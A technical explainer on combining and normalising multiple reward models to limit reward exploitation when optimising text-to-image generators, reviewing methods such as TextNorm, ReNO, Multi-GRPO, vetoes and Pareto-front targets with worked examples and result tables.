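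In a study on about 1,000 prompts, people preferred images from SD-Turbo optimised with all four rewards to those from plain SD-Turbo 77% of the time. The study included no comparison with images optimised for ImageReward alone, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from combining rewards.

### Calibrating scores with contrasting prompts

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, combined an ensemble with a method for correcting each model's score. They first built a benchmark, TIA2, to measure how well reward models detect prompt faithfulness. It has 550 prompts:

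- 100 varied prompts from sources such as DrawBench and Pick-a-Pic
- 150 that ask for one to six of the same object, such as "three deer"
- 300 that ask for two different objects, such as "a cat and a dog".

Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated 50 images for each prompt, and three annotators marked each image good or bad, based mainly on whether it matched the prompt. By majority vote, only 42% of the images were good.

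The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good image scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Random guessing gives 0.5. TextNorm, the study's own method, is applied here to both ImageReward and PickScore.

| Score | Varied prompts | Counting | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |
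| TextNorm ensemble | 0.788 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

PickScore did better than ImageReward at counting, which is surprising because its scores tend to strongly follow how attractive an image is. The images all came from one generator, so they may have differed less in attractiveness than images from several generators would.

TextNorm compares an image's score for the real prompt with its scores for similar prompts that mean something else. For "two dogs", these could include "three dogs" and "three cats". GPT-4 writes them, guided by examples of mistakes that generators often make. If x₀ is the real prompt, x₁ to xₘ are the contrasting ones and y is the image, the calibrated score is

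e^(r(x₀, y)/τ) / [e^(r(x₀, y)/τ) + e^(r(x₁, y)/τ) + … + e^(r(xₘ, y)/τ)].

This is a softmax across prompts, with τ controlling how sharply it separates them. The score is near 1 if the image fits the real prompt much better than the alternatives, and lower if another prompt fits about as well.

Kim and colleagues list ImageReward's scores for two images made for "a deer and an orange". The last row applies the formula with τ = 1, an illustrative value.

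| Prompt | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a deer and an orange | 1.750 | 0.377 |
| a deer | −0.028 | 1.097 |
| a deer and two oranges | 0.867 | −0.906 |
| a deer-like orange | 1.454 | 0.125 |
| an orange-like deer | 1.023 | 0.225 |
| Calibrated score for the real prompt | 0.36 | 0.20 |

Image 2 fits "a deer" better than the full prompt, so its orange is probably missing or hard to see. Image 1 fits the full prompt best, but it fits "a deer-like orange" almost as well, so its calibrated score is well below 1.

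Like SRPO, the method removes a bonus that doesn't depend on the prompt. If an image's beauty adds b to its score for every prompt, each term in the formula gains a factor of e^(b/τ), which cancels.

The researchers then combined the calibrated scores of ImageReward and PickScore. For prompts with two objects, they used the plain average. For the others, they subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

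combined score = mean − λ × variance.

With λ = 1, two scores of 0.5 give 0.5, while scores of 0.9 and 0.1, which have the same mean but a variance of 0.16, give 0.5 − 0.16 = 0.34. An image that only one model rates highly therefore loses some of its advantage.

Starting from PickScore, they measured the effect of each step across the whole benchmark.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.764 |
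| With random contrasting prompts | 0.641 |
| With GPT-4's contrasting prompts | 0.780 |
| With GPT-4's prompts and ImageReward added | 0.822 |

Random prompts made the AUROC much worse, probably because an image's scores for unrelated prompts mostly add noise. Good contrasting prompts raised it by 0.016, and the ensemble raised it by another 0.042. The ensemble apparently contributed more, but no ensemble using the original scores was tested. The values of τ and λ were also tuned on the benchmark, so the final AUROC may be slightly too high.

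To test optimisation by best-of-n, annotators compared images that the reward models had selected from batches of 16, 64 and 256. Against ImageReward's and PickScore's selections, the TextNorm ensemble's images won two to three times as many comparisons as they lost on prompt faithfulness, but their image quality was similar or slightly lower.

The researchers also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For supervised fine-tuning, they generated 100 images per prompt and trained the generator on the ten highest-scoring ones. The ensemble again won about twice as many comparisons on prompt faithfulness, with similar or slightly better image quality. Reinforcement learning improved faithfulness even more, but image quality got worse.

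Kim and colleagues suspect that this happened because they had tuned TextNorm on judgments of faithfulness, and reinforcement learning optimised that goal more strongly. TextNorm's formula may also have contributed. It cancels any bonus for beauty that applies to every prompt, so neither score in the ensemble does much to protect image quality. An ensemble can only protect a quality that at least one of its members measures. This may also be why Hong and colleagues still got oversaturated pictures when they added an object detector to HPSv2, since the detector does not penalise garish colours.

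### Ensembles in search

Search methods use a reward model, often called a verifier, to choose among many candidate images without training the generator. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the term "verifier hacking" in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* for searches that exploit a verifier's biases. They first saw it on ImageNet, where they selected the images that a classifier recognised most confidently. As the search grew, the images became easier to recognise but less varied.

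A similar trade-off appeared with the generator FLUX.1-dev. Selecting the best of 96 images by aesthetic score lowered the average CLIP score from 0.71 to 0.69, while selecting by CLIP score lowered the aesthetic score from 5.79 to 5.68. These opposite biases are a good reason to combine the two scores. Ranking the candidates separately by aesthetic score, CLIP score and ImageReward, then keeping the image with the best average rank, improved all three scores.

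That result is weak evidence, since the ensemble was selecting for those same scores. Ratings from Gemini 1.5 Flash are a better test. They covered prompt accuracy, originality, visual quality, consistency and emotional effect, and were 88.2 out of 100 for the ensemble's choices, 87.1 for ImageReward's choices and 84.3 without selection. The ensemble's lead over ImageReward is small for a test with 200 prompts and one image per prompt.

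On T2I-CompBench, ImageReward alone did better than the ensemble. Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025) ran a similar test in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, using the same three verifiers but a different generator, Infinity-2B. They chose from 195 images per prompt, compared with 64 in the test by Ma and colleagues.

| Category | FLUX.1-dev, no selection | ImageReward | Ensemble | Infinity-2B, no selection | ImageReward | Ensemble |
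|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.769 | 0.830 | 0.820 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Shape | 0.519 | 0.627 | 0.596 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Texture | 0.629 | 0.736 | 0.720 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Spatial relations | 0.243 | 0.315 | 0.304 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Counting | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.662 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Complex prompts | 0.360 | 0.381 | 0.375 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The ensemble scored lower than ImageReward alone in all six categories with FLUX.1-dev. With Infinity-2B it scored lower in four, higher on spatial relations and the same on counting. Ma and colleagues attribute the losses to the aesthetic predictor, which had a third of the weight in the ensemble even though selecting by aesthetic score alone lowered the texture score from 0.629 to 0.583. This resembles the toy case in which the second score is unrelated to quality. ImageReward's connection to BLIP may again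 exaggerate its lead in colour, shape and texture. But with FLUX.1-dev, ImageReward also scored higher on spatial relations, which the benchmark measures with an object detector.

A stronger single verifier can be a better choice than several weak ones. Riise and colleagues also tested LLaVA-OneVision, a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model fine-tuned to check whether images match their prompts. It scored 0.36 on spatial relations, compared with 0.29 for the ensemble, and matched or beat the ensemble in every other category. It is slower, though, taking 500 milliseconds per image, compared with 58 milliseconds for the three smaller verifiers combined.

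The aesthetic predictor is more useful for a different goal, repairing damaged pictures. *Tuning Real-World Image Restoration at Inference* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a restoration system based on FLUX.1-dev. At several points during denoising, the system tries small random changes, previews the results and keeps those with the best average rank across the same three verifiers.

The table shows FID and three of the five other measures used. DISTS measures how much a repaired picture differs from the undamaged original, while MANIQA and MUSIQ estimate quality from the repaired picture alone.

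| Verifier | DISTS (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | MANIQA | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.164 | 22.9 | 0.603 | 71.5 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.166 | 23.3 | 0.622 | 72.6 |
| CLIP score | 0.152 | 21.0 | 0.577 | 69.9 |
| ImageReward | 0.156 | 22.0 | 0.584 | 70.6 |
| All three | 0.141 | 19.8 | 0.666 | 74.2 |

Each verifier improved two of these measures and worsened the other two, while the ensemble improved all four. The ensemble also beat every pair of verifiers on all six measures. This is the strongest result for ensembles in search, but it relies on automatic measures, and the task constrains the generator's output much more than a text prompt does.

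The search results suggest choosing an ensemble's members to suit the task. An aesthetic predictor helps if people care about appearance and the other members give it little weight. If the only goal is to get colours and shapes right, adding an aesthetic predictor reduces the influence of a model that scores them more accurately.

### Staying close to the original generator

Other remedies limit how far an optimiser can exploit a reward's errors but don't correct them. The most common one penalises the generator for moving away from its original version. With a penalty strength β of 1, an image that the reward model overrates by 2 points becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as it would be if scored correctly.

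Averaging with a second model that doesn't share the error halves it from 2 points to 1, which reduces the factor from 7.4 to 2.7. Doubling the penalty strength β has the same effect on the error, but it also weakens the preference for images that are actually better. An image that deserves 2 more points than another would then gain a factor of only 2.7 over it instead of 7.4. The ensemble keeps the full factor if both models give the better image those 2 extra points. Adding a good second model can therefore reduce exploitation with less loss of quality than strengthening the penalty, but the penalty also limits errors that all the models share.

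*ReNO* applies the same idea to the starting noise. Random noise made of d numbers nearly always has a length close to √d, so the method adds

K = (d − 1) log(length) − length² / 2

to the reward, with a small weight. K is highest when the length is √(d − 1), which discourages noise that is unusually strong or weak. But it doesn't constrain the pattern of the noise, and Abdel Magid and colleagues still found large changes in apparent race when they optimised single rewards with this method.

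The limits seem to prevent the loss of variety that often comes with training a generator. Across 50 seeds per prompt, the average similarity of SD-Turbo's images fell from 0.77 to 0.71 after noise optimisation with all four rewards. Each image starts from different noise and the generator's weights don't change, so the generator can't be trained into a single style.

Keeping the search local can also lower image ratings. Ma and colleagues tried searching only near a starting noise or along a few denoising paths, partly to reduce verifier hacking. With the ensemble as verifier, Gemini rated the results 87.3 and 86.8, compared with 88.2 for choosing from independent images. The restrictions apparently excluded more good images than bad ones.

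### Stopping early

Stopping early limits exploitation because it gives the optimiser less time to find large errors in the reward model. It requires no extra computation, but someone has to decide when to stop. The reward being optimised is a poor basis for that decision, since it usually keeps rising while the images get worse.

*ReNO* limits optimisation to 50 steps and keeps the image with the highest combined reward. If the optimisation starts exploiting the rewards at step 30, the highest-scoring image may be one that exploits them, so the protection against exploitation comes mainly from the step limit.

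Kim and colleagues counted how many of the trained generator's images scored higher than the original generator's, and kept the earliest version with the highest count. This is safer than maximising the average reward, because a few extreme scores can't change the count much. It still depends on the reward model giving better images higher scores, so a more accurate ensemble improves both the training and the choice of when to stop.

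### Flattening the reward

RSA-FT is the method of Kim and Sim that counts a gain in reward only if it survives small changes. Its goal is to train on a flattened reward:

flattened reward(x) = lowest r(x′) for any image x′ within distance ρ of x.

The method scores each image by the lowest reward among nearby images. An image that scores 10 but can drop to 4 after a tiny change counts as 4, so it ranks below an image that scores 6 and never falls below 5.5 nearby. Checking every nearby image would be impossible, so the method estimates the lowest score by taking one step of length ρ against the reward's gradient.

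Flattening the reward resembles taking the lowest score from an ensemble, except that the scores come from one model applied to slightly different images. It can remove narrow spikes in the reward but not broad biases. If HPSv2.1 favours vivid colours, a vivid picture keeps its high score after a small change, so flattening does little to discourage it. Adding a second model without that bias could help.

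The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on HPSv2.1 with two gradient methods, AlignProp and ReFL, and tested on prompts from HPD v2.

| Training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with flattening | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL with flattening | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

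Flattening helped AlignProp far more than ReFL, which already improved all three scores without it. The gains were smaller still with Stable Diffusion 3, a stronger generator, where ReFL lowered PickScore from 22.40 to 22.37 and flattening brought it to 22.41. PickScore is a weak check because it shares a backbone with HPSv2.1, so the ImageReward results are more convincing.

In a study with 17 participants, people preferred the look of images from flattened training 57% to 65% of the time and judged them more faithful to the prompt 57% to 68% of the time, depending on the generator and training method. Kim and Sim acknowledge that the study is too small to be conclusive.

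Flattening needs only one reward model, which can make it useful when memory is limited. In *ReNO*, going from the CLIP score alone to all four rewards raised the time per image from 10 to 20 seconds and memory use from 10 to 15 GB. Flattening and combining reward models address different errors, so using both could work better. Kim and Sim suggest extending their method to several reward models, but they tested it with only one.

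## How to combine the scores

ImageReward and PickScore use different scales, so when their scores are added, the choice of units can decide which image ranks higher. Kim and colleagues list scores for images that annotators had accepted or rejected as matching the prompt. The table shows two pairs, with PickScore computed without the temperature. Neither BLIP-2, a successor to BLIP, nor the CLIP model here was trained on preferences.

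| Score | Apple and deer, accepted | Apple and deer, rejected | Book and teddy bear, accepted | Book and teddy bear, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.800 | 1.453 | 1.288 | 1.459 |
| PickScore | 0.227 | 0.208 | 0.223 | 0.225 |
| CLIP | 0.379 | 0.360 | 0.324 | 0.352 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.387 | 0.458 | 0.386 | 0.417 |

For "an apple and a deer", adding the raw ImageReward and PickScore values gives 1.027 for the accepted image and 1.661 for the rejected one, so the wrong image ranks higher. If PickScore is first multiplied by 100, the sums become 23.5 and 22.3, and the accepted image ranks higher.

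The factor of 100 is close to PickScore's temperature, so it turns PickScore differences into log-odds. ImageReward differences are already close to log-odds. With this scaling, PickScore predicts an 87% chance that people prefer the accepted image, and ImageReward predicts a 66% chance that they prefer the rejected one. The sum agrees with the more confident model, which is right in this case.

For "a book and a teddy bear", both models score the rejected image higher, as do CLIP and BLIP-2. Any rule whose combined score rises when all the individual scores rise, including a weighted sum with positive weights, will therefore pick the rejected image. Correcting this kind of error requires new information, such as scores from a different kind of model or scores for contrasting prompts.

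### Choosing the members

The members of an ensemble should differ in backbone and training data. In the apple and deer example, the four models split by backbone family: CLIP and PickScore favored one image, while BLIP-2 and ImageReward favored the other. A single pair proves little, but users can run the same check on more pairs with known human choices.

Suppose that two reward models each get 60 out of 200 such pairs wrong, an error rate of 30%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 200 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 18 pairs. If they are both wrong on 40 pairs, or 20%, the correlation of their errors is

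(0.20 − 0.30 × 0.30) / (0.30 × 0.70) = 0.52.

A candidate with a lower correlation can be the better second member even if it is slightly less accurate.

Accuracy still matters, but the test data should be independent of the models. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides reward models into strong and weak by how well they predict human choices. It reports accuracies of 60.3% for CLIP, 72.9% for HPS, 87.6% for ICT and 88.5% for HP. However, ICT and HP are the team's own models, and half of the test data comes from the team's own dataset, which adds images from newer generators. On pairs that Pick-a-Pic users judged, the combined ICT-HP score was less accurate than PickScore. A different test set could therefore change which models count as strong.

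### Fixed weights

The simplest rule multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results:

combined score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ.

*ReNO* uses this rule for its four rewards and sets the weights by assuming a typical range for each score. The last two columns of the table use a different measure of influence, based on how much each score rose for SD-Turbo when the method optimised only the other three.

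| Score | Weight | Assumed range | Weight × range | Average rise | Weight × rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 1.0 | −2 to 2 | 4.0 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| HPSv2.1 | 5.0 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.044 | 0.220 |
| PickScore | 0.05 | 20 to 30 | 0.5 | 1.204 | 0.060 |
| CLIP score | 1.0 | 0 to 1 | 1.0 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

The CLIP score has about half the influence of PickScore when measured by how much each score actually rises, although the assumed ranges imply twice as much. This is because CLIP scores vary over a much narrower range than the assumed 0 to 1.

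The weights also look very different in log-odds. If HPSv2.1's temperature is 100, one unit of log-odds from either HPSv2.1 or PickScore adds 0.05 to the combined score, while one unit from ImageReward adds 0.97. An ImageReward prediction therefore counts almost 20 times as much as an equally confident one from either of the other models. This may suit a user who cares most about prompt faithfulness.

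In the apple and deer example, ImageReward and PickScore with these weights together give the accepted image 1.94 and the rejected one 2.49. To make up the difference, HPSv2.1 would have to score the accepted image about 0.11 higher than the rejected one, a gap of more than half its assumed range.

Someone with human comparisons from the intended users can estimate the weights instead of guessing them. For two reward models, this means fitting w₁ and w₂ in

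P(image 1 wins) = sigmoid(w₁ × difference in score 1 + w₂ × difference in score 2).

A model that adds no information beyond the other gets a weight near zero. The weight estimates are unstable when the two scores are highly correlated, because the data contain too little information to separate their effects.

With fixed weights, a score's influence changes when its spread changes. Generators' scores are spread about four times as widely under HPSv2.1 as under HPSv2, so loading HPSv2 by mistake would cut the score's influence to roughly a quarter. The spread can also change during training, as images come to score more alike on one model but not on another.

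### Z-scores and ranks

A z-score replaces fixed units with the spread among the images under comparison:

z = (score − mean) / standard deviation.

For best-of-n selection, each model's scores should be standardized using the mean and standard deviation of its scores for the candidates from one prompt. Subtracting that mean also removes the constant that preference training leaves undetermined for each prompt.

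Z-scores are of little use with very few candidates. With two images, each reward model's z-scores are +1 and −1, however large the difference between the raw scores. In the apple and deer example, the two images would tie.

Z-scores can also magnify noise. PickScores of 22.00, 22.01, 22.02 and 22.03 get the same z-scores as 20, 21, 22 and 23, although the first four images are practically equal. One remedy is to set a minimum standard deviation. For PickScore, 0.2 would be reasonable, since a difference of 0.2 corresponds to only a 55% predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring image.

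With rank averaging, each model ranks the candidates, and the image with the best average rank wins. This discards the size of the differences between scores. The table compares several rules on five images with invented scores. The disagreement penalty subtracts the variance of an image's two z-scores from their mean.

| Image | ImageReward | PickScore | Mean z-score | Average rank | Mean z-score with penalty | Lowest z-score |
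|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 21.5 | **0.92** | 2.5 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.9 | 21.7 | 0.33 | 2.5 | **0.33** | **0.28** |
| C | 0.3 | 22.0 | 0.19 | **2.0** | −0.38 | −0.57 |
| D | 0.2 | 21.8 | −0.07 | 3.0 | −0.48 | −0.71 |
| E | 0.1 | 20.5 | −1.38 | 5.0 | −1.65 | −1.90 |

A has the highest mean z-score because its ImageReward score is very high. If A really is that good, this is the right choice, but if A has a quirk that ImageReward overrates, the error has decided the result despite the averaging. Z-scores limit such errors only loosely, since a single outlier among 100 candidates can have a z-score of almost 10.

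Average rank picks C. It gives A no extra credit for a large lead over B, which protects against outliers but also ignores real differences in quality. The result can also depend on an image that nobody would choose. If D is removed, A, B and C tie with an average rank of 2.

Ranks also have no useful gradient, because a small change to an image usually leaves its rank unchanged. They therefore suit best-of-n and other search methods better than training that backpropagates through the reward model.

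### Disagreement penalties and lowest scores

The penalty for disagreement and the lowest-score rule both pick B, the only image that scores above average on both models. Either rule makes sense when a bad image would cause problems and a decent one is good enough.

Kim and colleagues apply their variance penalty, with weight λ, to calibrated scores between 0 and 1. Copying their λ to z-scores can cause trouble. For two members with scores a and b, the formula is

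(a + b)/2 − λ × ((a − b)/2)².

If one model's score, a, is more than 1/λ above the other's, b, raising a lowers the penalised score. With λ = 1, this can't happen when scores are between 0 and 1, because the gap cannot exceed 1, but z-scores often differ by more than 1. Image A's z-scores are 1.84 and 0, and reducing the first to 1 would raise its penalised score from 0.07 to 0.25. An optimiser could therefore raise the penalised score by making an image worse according to one model, even if that model was right. A smaller λ avoids this for the gaps that occur in practice.

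The lowest-score rule is

combined score = min(z₁, z₂, …, zₖ).

Taking the minimum of the scores never penalises an improvement in any one of them, but an irrelevant member can give a good image a low combined score. For example, a text-reading program might do this when the prompt doesn't ask for text. In gradient training, only the member that gives the lowest score affects each update, so training can switch back and forth between improving different scores.

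Normalisation is essential when taking the lower of the two scores, because their scales determine which one is lower. On raw scores for the apple and deer images, PickScore is lower than ImageReward (0.227 and 0.208), which favours the accepted image. If PickScore is multiplied by 100, ImageReward is always lower, which favours the rejected image.

### Combining rewards in GRPO

GRPO already normalises rewards within each group of images generated from the same prompt. With several rewards, a program can either add them and normalise the total, or normalise each one and add the results. The two orders give different training signals.

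Suppose that two pass-or-fail tests check the number and colour of objects, and that the generator makes two images for each of two prompts.

| Image | Tests passed | Advantage if rewards are added first | Sum of separate advantages | Sum after batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, image 1 | None | −1 | −1 | −0.63 |
| Prompt 1, image 2 | Number | +1 | +1 | +0.63 |
| Prompt 2, image 1 | None | −1 | −2 | −1.26 |
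| Prompt 2, image 2 | Both | +1 | +2 | +1.26 |

Adding the scores before normalising them gives totals of 0 and 1 for the first prompt and 0 and 2 for the second. Normalising then turns both pairs into −1 and +1, so passing both tests scores no higher than passing one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls this "reward collapse".

*GDPO* (2026) avoids this problem by applying GRPO's usual advantage formula to each reward separately. It then adds the advantages and normalises the sums over the whole batch, so that updates don't grow with the number of rewards. In the example, the image that passed both tests keeps twice the advantage of the one that passed only one. *GDPO* reports better results on both correctness and format when training language models to use tools. *APE* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method to train small language models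 that rewrite prompts for an unchanged image generator.

Exact ties are rare with continuous scores such as PickScore. The more common problem is that one reward varies much more than another. *Multi-GRPO* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write text in a requested colour, using three rewards. The first measures how accurately the image spells the text, the second uses a vision-language model to check the text's colour, and the third is PickScore divided by 26.

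Dividing PickScore by 26 brings it close to the other two rewards in size, but also shrinks its differences. A one-point difference, which predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring image 73% of the time, becomes 0.038. The next table shows the effect on four invented images, using just spelling and PickScore.

| Image | Spelling | PickScore | Advantage if rewards are added first | Sum of separate advantages |
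|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 21.5 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 22.5 | 1.06 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 21.5 | −1.06 | −2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 22.5 | −0.93 | 0 |

If the rewards are added before normalising, the spelling reward determines almost all of the advantage. Normalising each reward separately gives the two equal influence, so an attractive image with bad spelling gets the same advantage as a plain one with good spelling. Someone who cares more about spelling should give its reward a larger weight after normalising.

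Lyu and colleagues' results on 914 test prompts follow the same pattern. "Unscaled" adds the three advantages, while ordinary Multi-GRPO divides their sum by three.

| Training | Text colour | Spelling | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.814 | 0.654 | 22.24 |
| Flow-GRPO, rewards added first | 0.947 | 0.943 | 22.59 |
| Multi-GRPO | 0.952 | 0.938 | 23.31 |
| Multi-GRPO, unscaled | 0.984 | 0.955 | 23.78 |

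Flow-GRPO improved the text in its images but barely raised PickScore. The text often looked like a flat label pasted onto the picture, while Multi-GRPO's text fitted the scene better. Multi-GRPO also changes how the generator explores by branching from shared early denoising steps. Branching alone raised PickScore only modestly, and normalising the scores separately raised it further.

The unscaled version's lead may come partly from stronger training, because dividing every advantage by three weakens the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the original generator. Anyone switching between these versions should therefore retune the learning rate and the penalty.

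Lyu and colleagues also tested whether a larger fixed weight could work as well as separate normalisation. They still added the rewards before normalising, but raised PickScore's weight from 1 to 4, 7 and 10. PickScore improved with each increase, but spelling and colour got worse. Separate normalisation had the best spelling and colour of all these runs. Its PickScore was higher than with a weight of 4 and competitive with the larger weights.

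A fixed weight can't reproduce the effect of separate normalisation because the right weight differs between prompts. A weight of 10 on PickScore may still be too small to matter when the images vary widely in spelling, but it outweighs the small remaining differences when they all spell the text nearly correctly. Separate normalisation adjusts the balance for each prompt's images. The evidence comes from only one dataset, though, and all the measures are rewards that the training optimised.

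Separate normalisation has its own weakness with rare results. If only one image in a group of 24 passes a test, its advantage for that reward is √23 ≈ 4.8. The generator then learns quickly from a real success, but it learns just as quickly from an image that the test passed by mistake. Clipping extreme advantages or setting a minimum standard deviation limits the effect of such mistakes.

### Gates and vetoes

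Some rewards make sense only for some prompts. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, describe a system that switches rewards on and off according to the prompt. It uses three main rewards:

- **Preference** comes from PickScore or from a new model that learned from about five million votes on Arena, a public site for comparing generators.
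- **Faithfulness** is the share of yes-or-no questions about the requested content that a vision-language model answers with "yes". If an object is missing, questions about its colour or position automatically count as failed.
- **Constraint** works in the same way, but its questions check for unwanted additions, such as scenery behind a logo that should have no background.

The system converts each reward to a z-score and adds them with equal weights:

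R = preference + faithfulness + g × constraint.

The gate g is 1 if the prompt requires strict adherence and 0 otherwise. For example, g is 0 for "Cat in red moccasins" because the prompt leaves the background open, and penalising additions would make the picture needlessly bare. A language model labels each prompt as strict or not in advance. In a test on 400 prompts, its labels matched the researchers' 89.5% of the time.

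The researchers examined failures of a generator trained on these rewards and found two recurring kinds of reward hacking. It added garbled text, and it made pictures look like photographs when the prompt asked for another style. They built a detector for each fault and used it as a veto on the preference reward:

vetoed preference = z − v × max(z, 0).

Here v is 1 if a relevant detector finds a fault and 0 if not. When v is 1, a preference score of 1.5 becomes 0, while a score of −0.4 stays the same. Avoiding the fault adds nothing to the score, so the generator can't get extra reward just by satisfying the detectors.

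Using the mean of the whole batch to compute the z-scores could weaken the veto. The batch mixes prompts, so the z-scores still contain each prompt's arbitrary constant. Suppose all the images for one prompt fall below the batch mean, with preference z-scores of −1.2, −1.0, −0.9 and −0.2, and the last image has garbled text. The veto leaves the −0.2 unchanged, so that image keeps the highest preference score in its group. Normalising preference within each prompt would fix this.

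The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 preferred the trained generator's images to those of the original, FLUX.2 [dev]. The figures are percentages for 1,000 prompts, with 95% intervals of roughly ±2.5 points.

| Rewards | PickScore, Gemini | Arena model, Gemini | PickScore, GPT | Arena model, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 46.1 | 50.7 | 51.7 | 41.7 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 57.7 | 58.9 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
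| With gated constraint | 58.1 | 64.2 | 61.1 | 56.1 |
| With gated constraint and veto | 57.1 | 63.5 | 58.5 | 56.7 |
| Average of the last two generators | 62.6 | 66.0 | 62.3 | 57.2 |

Faithfulness alone did worst, at about 37% with either judge, so the gain came from combining it with preference. Removing the gate, so that the constraint reward applied to every prompt, lowered the Gemini win rate from 58.1% to 52.0% with PickScore and from 64.2% to 60.5% with the Arena model.

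The veto didn't raise the overall win rate, but it did much better than adding the detectors' results as another reward, which gave only 41.9% with PickScore and 52.6% with the Arena model. A veto is therefore a relatively safe way to act against a fault, but someone has to find the fault first.

The last row averages the weight changes of two generators, one trained with the veto and one without, instead of combining more scores. Of the 1,000 prompts, the generator trained without the veto clearly lost to the original on 204, and the one trained with it clearly lost on 234. Both clearly lost on 92 prompts, about twice as many as chance would predict, but most of each generator's losses were on prompts where the other did not clearly lose. Averaging these two generators helped more than averaging two versions from the same training run.

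These win rates are probably a little high, because the researchers chose the best of five checkpoints on the same 1,000 prompts. On 791 prompts from another benchmark, without choosing a checkpoint again, the averaged generator won 60.1%. People also preferred it in blind comparisons on Arena, where its rating rose from 1,133 to 1,202. Under the usual Elo formula, that 69-point gain corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Applying the three main rewards and a text-accuracy reward to another generator, Ideogram 4, produced a smaller gain, from 1,204 to 1,224.

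None of the experiments isolates the effect of separate normalisation. Ban and colleagues also trained FLUX.2 with an older recipe that uses a weighted combination of PickScore, HPSv2 and the CLIP score, and adds object and text rewards in some stages. The resulting model won only 29.0% of comparisons against the original generator. The rewards and training schedule also differed, so the weighted combination may not be the cause. Still, the result shows that training on an ensemble of the older scores can make a strong modern generator worse.

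### Aiming at the Pareto front

An image is on the Pareto front for its prompt if no other image scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. In the five-image example, A, B and C are on the front. C beats D on both scores, and all three beat E. Using the front avoids having to choose a single trade-off between the rewards, and changing a score's units doesn't affect which images are on it.

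Selecting images by Pareto front becomes less selective as the number of rewards grows. If the rewards' scores are unrelated to each other, about 4 or 5 of 50 images would be on the front with two rewards, but about 19 with four. Adding a weak reward can therefore put many mediocre images on the front.

Ba and colleagues use the Pareto front as a training target. They argue that reward hacking occurs because existing methods pursue the same maximum reward for every prompt, although some prompts allow higher scores than others. The loss they criticise is a constant minus the weighted sum of the rewards. The constant has no effect on the gradient, so its value can't be the cause. A better explanation is that this loss keeps pushing every score upwards, whereas training towards a target can stop once the scores reach it.

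Their method first generates 50 images per prompt with the original generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, scores them with ICT, HP, CLIP and HPS, and keeps the front. During training, it takes new images that every point on the front beats and calculates the cheapest way to move their scores onto the front. This is an optimal transport problem:

minimise Σ γ(i, j) × (distance between image i's scores and front point j)².

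Here γ(i, j) is the share of image i assigned to front point j. Each front point must receive a share, which discourages the generator from optimizing only the easiest reward. The gradient of the total cost then updates the generator.

Unlike the front, the distances depend on the units, so the rewards still need a common scale. In the five-image example, the squared distance from E to C is 2.29 with PickScore's temperature and 0.04 without it, and nearly all of the 0.04 comes from ImageReward.

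GPT-4o periodically checks the images for early signs of reward hacking. If it finds them, the system removes the reward that caused them and returns to an earlier version of the generator. Once only the two strong rewards, ICT and HP, remain, the target for each new image becomes the set of other new images that beat it on both. This lets the front advance beyond what the original generator could make.

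After training, 48.0% of images scored higher than the original generator's on both ICT and HP, compared with 36.2% for the best alternative, which trained on HP alone. Replacing optimal transport with a simpler target reduced the method's share to 18.2%. But the CLIP score, one of the rewards the method started with, improved for only 43.6% of images.

Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the new method's images to the original generator's 76.3% of the time, to those from a weighted sum of the four rewards 79.6% of the time, and to those from training on HP alone 61.3% of the time. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from using HP and dropping the weaker rewards, and the Pareto target may have added a smaller improvement.

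The front can also contain bad images. Barring ties, it always includes the image with the highest score on each reward, even if that score is too high. In the book and teddy bear example, the rejected image scores higher than the accepted one on all four rewards, so a front built from that pair would contain only the rejected image, and training would move the generator towards it.

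## How to check that an optimised generator has improved

If every reward model in an ensemble overrates images with the same fault, no way of combining their scores can correct the error, so a higher combined score doesn't show that a generator has improved. An audit compares the optimised generator with the original using evidence that played no part in training. It is best to plan the audit before training starts, because people may be tempted afterwards to choose prompts and measures that make the new generator look good.

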